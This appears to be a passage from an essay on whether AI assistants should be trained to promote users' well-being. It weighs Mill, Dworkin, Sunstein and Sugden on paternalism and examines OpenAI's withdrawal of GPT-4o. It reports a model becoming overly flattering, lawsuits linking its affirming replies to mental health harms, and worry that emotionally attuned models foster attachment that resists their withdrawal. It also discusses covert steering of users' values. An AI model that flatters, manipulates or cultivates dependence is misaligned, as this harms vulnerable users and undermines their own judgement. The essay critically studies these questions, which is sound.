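Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He also thought that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not someone else could design a better one. Dworkin separates these two arguments in his original article, *Paternalism*. The first appeals to good results, so it creates only a presumption against interference, which an outsider who did know better could overcome. The second appeals to the value of free choice and doesn't depend on who knows better.

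This second argument also affects measurement. If making one's own decisions is part of a good life, a user whom an assistant steered to a mood rating of 7 could be worse off than one who reached 6 alone. A mood questionnaire wouldn't show which user had been steered. The developer could ask whether users felt in charge of their decisions, but people steered without noticing would probably say yes.

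The economist Robert Sugden argues against the idea that people have hidden "true" preferences that a helper could serve. *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review of his book, retells his example of a man called Joe, who wants whatever is at the front of a café display, whether cake or fruit. Sugden then imagines SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect intelligence, memory and self-control, and who also wants whatever is at the front. Since SuperReasoner makes no mistakes, Joe's changing preference needn't be a mistake either, and the display needn't be misleading him about what he really wants. Similarly, the user may want comfort on Sunday night and independence on Monday morning without either wish being false.

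In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that preferences don't have to be consistent to deserve respect, because people often work out what they want as they go along. They also argue that outsiders rarely know enough to correct a bias, since they would need to know how large it is and what the person already does about it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user's partner is losing interest, and the user's first guess is 40%. If the user has learned to halve such guesses, they will reach 20% on their own. An assistant trained to halve every anxious user's estimate would then lower it to 10%, making the user less accurate than they would be without help.

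Mill also valued variety, because people discover better ways to live by trying different ones. Some couples discuss every problem as soon as it arises, while others wait, or raise it through a relative. If the leading assistants all encouraged the first approach, fewer people would try the others, and there would be less evidence that they can work.

These arguments count most heavily against optimising for a user's well-being, which requires knowing what each person values and how much. Guarding only against serious harm requires much less knowledge. But some people knowingly accept serious risks, and a safeguard based only on other people's judgements could override their choices.

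### Improvement as users judge it

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend changes to how choices are presented that leave every option open, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. They answer the charge of imposing values by saying, in a passage Sugden quotes, that the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A developer could adopt the same standard by asking users whether they are glad of the assistant's influence.

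Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes that the "as judged by themselves" standard is ambiguous and distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people know what they want and only need help getting it, such as directions to an address. In the second, people have a self-control problem they want to overcome. In the third, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the influence itself creates the preference they later use to judge it.

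Helping someone find a therapist they have decided to see is an example of the first kind. Helping a user stop checking their phone at night, as they asked, is an example of the second. Relationship advice is often of the third kind. If an assistant encourages a user to be more independent of their partner, the user may come to value independence and approve of the advice for that reason.

With invented numbers, suppose the user can stay as they are or become more independent over the next year:

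| | Today's judgement | Next year's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 7 | 7 |
| Become more independent | 3 | 8 |

The user would refuse the change today but would be glad of it next year. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, applies his theory of big decisions to this problem. The theory combines the values a person holds at different times. If today's judgement has weight w and next year's has weight 1 − w, becoming more independent scores 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w, which exceeds 7 only if w is below 0.2. The disagreement therefore depends on w, but someone still has to choose it, and the user's own judgement can't settle the choice because today's judgement conflicts with next year's.

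Sugden thinks that comparing judgements before and after misses the main difficulty. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises his reply that if what people prefer depends on the context, their preferences can't determine which context they should be in. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no single answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy either way. They suggest that a broader account of welfare might sometimes settle the choice. But a developer that applied its own account would be replacing the user's judgement with its own, which the standard was supposed to prevent.

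Some defenders of nudging no longer rely on hidden preferences. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman accepts that behavioural economics has undermined the appeal to such preferences, but still thinks a choice can be flawed by another standard. That standard may be enough to criticise a choice based on a false belief, such as the belief that a chatbot has uncovered a conspiracy, but it is less helpful for deciding how much independence someone should want.

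A cautious developer could choose to encourage a change only if users want it beforehand and still approve of it later. Some people would then miss a change they would have been grateful for, but this seems reasonable for a company that users approached for advice and that has no authority over them.

### Wanting to want something else

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. This distinction offers another way to decide which of a person's wishes to serve. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. Someone who hides the drug at the addict's request is helping them do what they want on reflection.

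Optimising for a user's well-being works well when the user has stated a goal. If the user writes in January, "Stop me when I start asking about this again", an assistant that reminds them in March is following an instruction. The reminder might be unwelcome, but the user consented to it. Anthropic similarly judges whether reliance is acceptable by asking whether the person would endorse it on reflection.

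If the user hasn't stated a goal, the developer has to guess one. Many people would agree that they ought to spend less time on their phones, but perhaps only because they think they should say so. Others have never considered whether they want to be someone who asks for reassurance. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a deeper objection in 1975: a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it needs some further reason to take priority over a first-order one. If a user says they want to be less needy after months of talking to an assistant that praises independence, that second-order desire may have come from the assistant.

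People's general views can differ from their choices in a chat. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people about support with a personal problem, they rated emotional support as much more important from someone close than from an AI (d = 0.77). For practical information, the difference was close to zero. Yet when another group tried three chatbots, most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People's general views might be more considered than their choices in a chat, or people might not have known how much they would like a sympathetic chatbot until they tried it.

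### Whether any default is neutral

Defenders of well-being training can reply that leaving well-being out of the objective doesn't stop an assistant from influencing users. An assistant trained on approval still affects them, just as a cafeteria manager who arranges the food at random still affects what students eat.

This reply rebuts the claim that approval training is the hands-off option, but it doesn't show that a developer may steer users wherever it thinks best. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, but that doesn't justify hiding the cake. An assistant can also respond to a user's resistance by trying a different argument and returning to the subject next week, so training it to produce a particular choice would give it far more influence than the arrangement of food has.

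Some defaults also depend less than others on a view of the good life. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their neutral chatbot to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and didn't have to tell it what a satisfying social life is. The fact that every default has effects is therefore a reason to remove distortions that approval training creates, such as unwarranted agreement. But a developer needs a separate justification, normally the user's consent, to replace them with a preference for particular friendships, habits or careers.

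### Opt-in modes

Anderson and colleagues argue that the well-being mode is not paternalistic because users choose it and can overrule the assistant. When the assistant pushes back, it has to give a brief reason based on the user's stated goals and the evidence. It could begin with a gentle suggestion, move on to a direct challenge, and recommend outside support only when more is at stake. They warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it.

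They also concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people. For example, users would hardly be choosing freely between buttons labelled "Growth" and "Just agree with me". They want providers to have these design decisions audited too.

Users may also want to withdraw their consent later. Someone who chose a coach in January may want to switch it off on a bad night in March, which could be when they need it most. If the developer prevents this, it is overriding them. One solution is to let users decide in advance how hard it should be to change their minds. In the pension scheme Save More Tomorrow, which Dworkin describes, employees commit now to saving part of their future pay rises. A user could likewise ask for a ten-minute wait before the coach switches off. This delay is much easier to defend than one the company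 imposes, because the user chose it and could set it to zero.

The greater difficulty is that the people who would benefit most may never choose the coaching mode. Suppose constant reassurance harms 100 of 1,000 users. If 20% of the unharmed users choose the mode but only 5% of the harmed ones do, it reaches 180 people who don't need it and only 5 of the 100 who do. If the mode were the default and 80% of each group kept it, it would reach 80 of the harmed users, but also 720 people who neither needed it nor asked for it.

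A developer can improve on both results by having the assistant offer the coach at a useful moment, such as the fourth Sunday in a row. More of the people who need it would then have to choose, though they could still decline. Because some will decline, an opt-in mode can't replace a minimum standard for the default. Anderson and colleagues don't propose changing the default, which avoids imposing values on anyone but leaves users who decline with the assistant that is harming them.

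### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o tested some of these ideas on real users. GPT-4o was the ChatGPT model that became too flattering after an April 2025 update, which OpenAI reversed. Many users loved its warm style. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people protested.

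In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from that week. Some people had built their work around the model, and others were grieving for a friend. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Among the 31 posts that described the change in strongly coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. This suggests that people objected to losing the choice as well as the model. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

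In September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional. OpenAI had announced this kind of switching earlier that month as a safety measure.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models had improved in personality and let users adjust their warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a petition that disputed the figure on the grounds that free users couldn't select the model and the system kept moving paying users to GPT-5.

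OpenAI may have had other reasons for withdrawing GPT-4o. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an automatically written summary, reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. It presents the lawsuits as the cause of the withdrawal, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them. Fidji Simo, a senior executive at OpenAI, said that newer models had more guardrails against "bad attachments", according to *OpenAI is officially killing GPT-4o and users are freaking out (again)* (2026).

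Under Dworkin's conditions, the withdrawal was not clearly paternalistic. Users hadn't consented, but they also had no obvious claim to keep one model forever, and OpenAI's stated reasons were mostly commercial. The switching in September fits the conditions much better. OpenAI overrode an explicit choice, usually without asking, to protect the person who had made it. It could have told users at that moment that another model was answering and why, and still kept most of the protection.

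The protests are hard to interpret. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If so, the model's influence partly shaped the users' judgement. But a company could dismiss any complaint from devoted customers this way, and would take further objections as more evidence that it was right. The posts also contain arguments that don't depend on attachment. Of the 22,879 posts that Wu found to give a reason, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

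Those posts don't show whether losing GPT-4o was good or bad for its users. OpenAI could have found out by withdrawing the model from consenting users at randomly assigned times, but as far as the public record shows, it didn't. If some users were in serious danger, though, it would have been hard to justify leaving any of them with the model for a comparison.

The campaign has continued since then. Some users had started making their own replacements before the shutdown (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). According to 量子位, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February, and the largest petition had 23,930 signatures by October. In July, a coalition asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports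 that OpenAI has not responded. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

OpenAI used feedback from GPT-4o's users to shape GPT-5.1, but it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's schedule. Developers received three months' notice, while ChatGPT users received 15 days.

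Lai recommends planning for such endings with archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Giving users longer notice would be a simple start. None of these measures requires OpenAI to decide whether a user's attachment was good for them.

### Children and people in crisis

The objection from autonomy assumes the user is a competent adult. Mill reversed the burden of proof for children, so anyone who opposes protecting a child has to explain why. This makes it easier to justify turning a well-being mode on by default for users under 18, not training that mode for engagement, and making some limits impossible to remove. It doesn't justify deceiving teenagers, who also need accurate information and are learning to make decisions for themselves.

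Treating children differently requires knowing which users are children. OpenAI has introduced a system in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are minors, and such a system flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would flag 45 minors and about 48 adults, so more than half of the people it restricted would be adults. Those adults should have an easy way to correct the mistake, preferably one that doesn't require identity documents.

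People in crisis are a different case, because the reason to intervene is temporary. Dworkin suggests that everyone might agree in advance to short-term interventions against suicide, since anyone can become depressed and a depressed person may not be choosing freely. On that basis, an assistant could refuse to describe suicide methods, ask whether the person is safe and refer them to a crisis service. This is like stopping someone at the damaged bridge to find out what they know. Dworkin's argument supports a pause and an offer of help, but not treating every later conversation about sadness as an emergency.

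Delusions involve a mistake about facts. Dworkin's example is a man who tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. Restraining him doesn't override his values, since he doesn't want to fall. For the same reason, an assistant that declines to confirm a user's belief that strangers are sending them coded messages isn't imposing a view of how to live. But it is hard to tell a delusion from a merely unusual belief using only what the user has typed.

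Some people can give consent before a crisis begins. For example, a user with bipolar disorder could, while well, describe their early signs of mania to the assistant and ask it to point them out if they appear and suggest calling a particular friend. The reminder would follow the user's own instructions, even if they dismissed it when it came.
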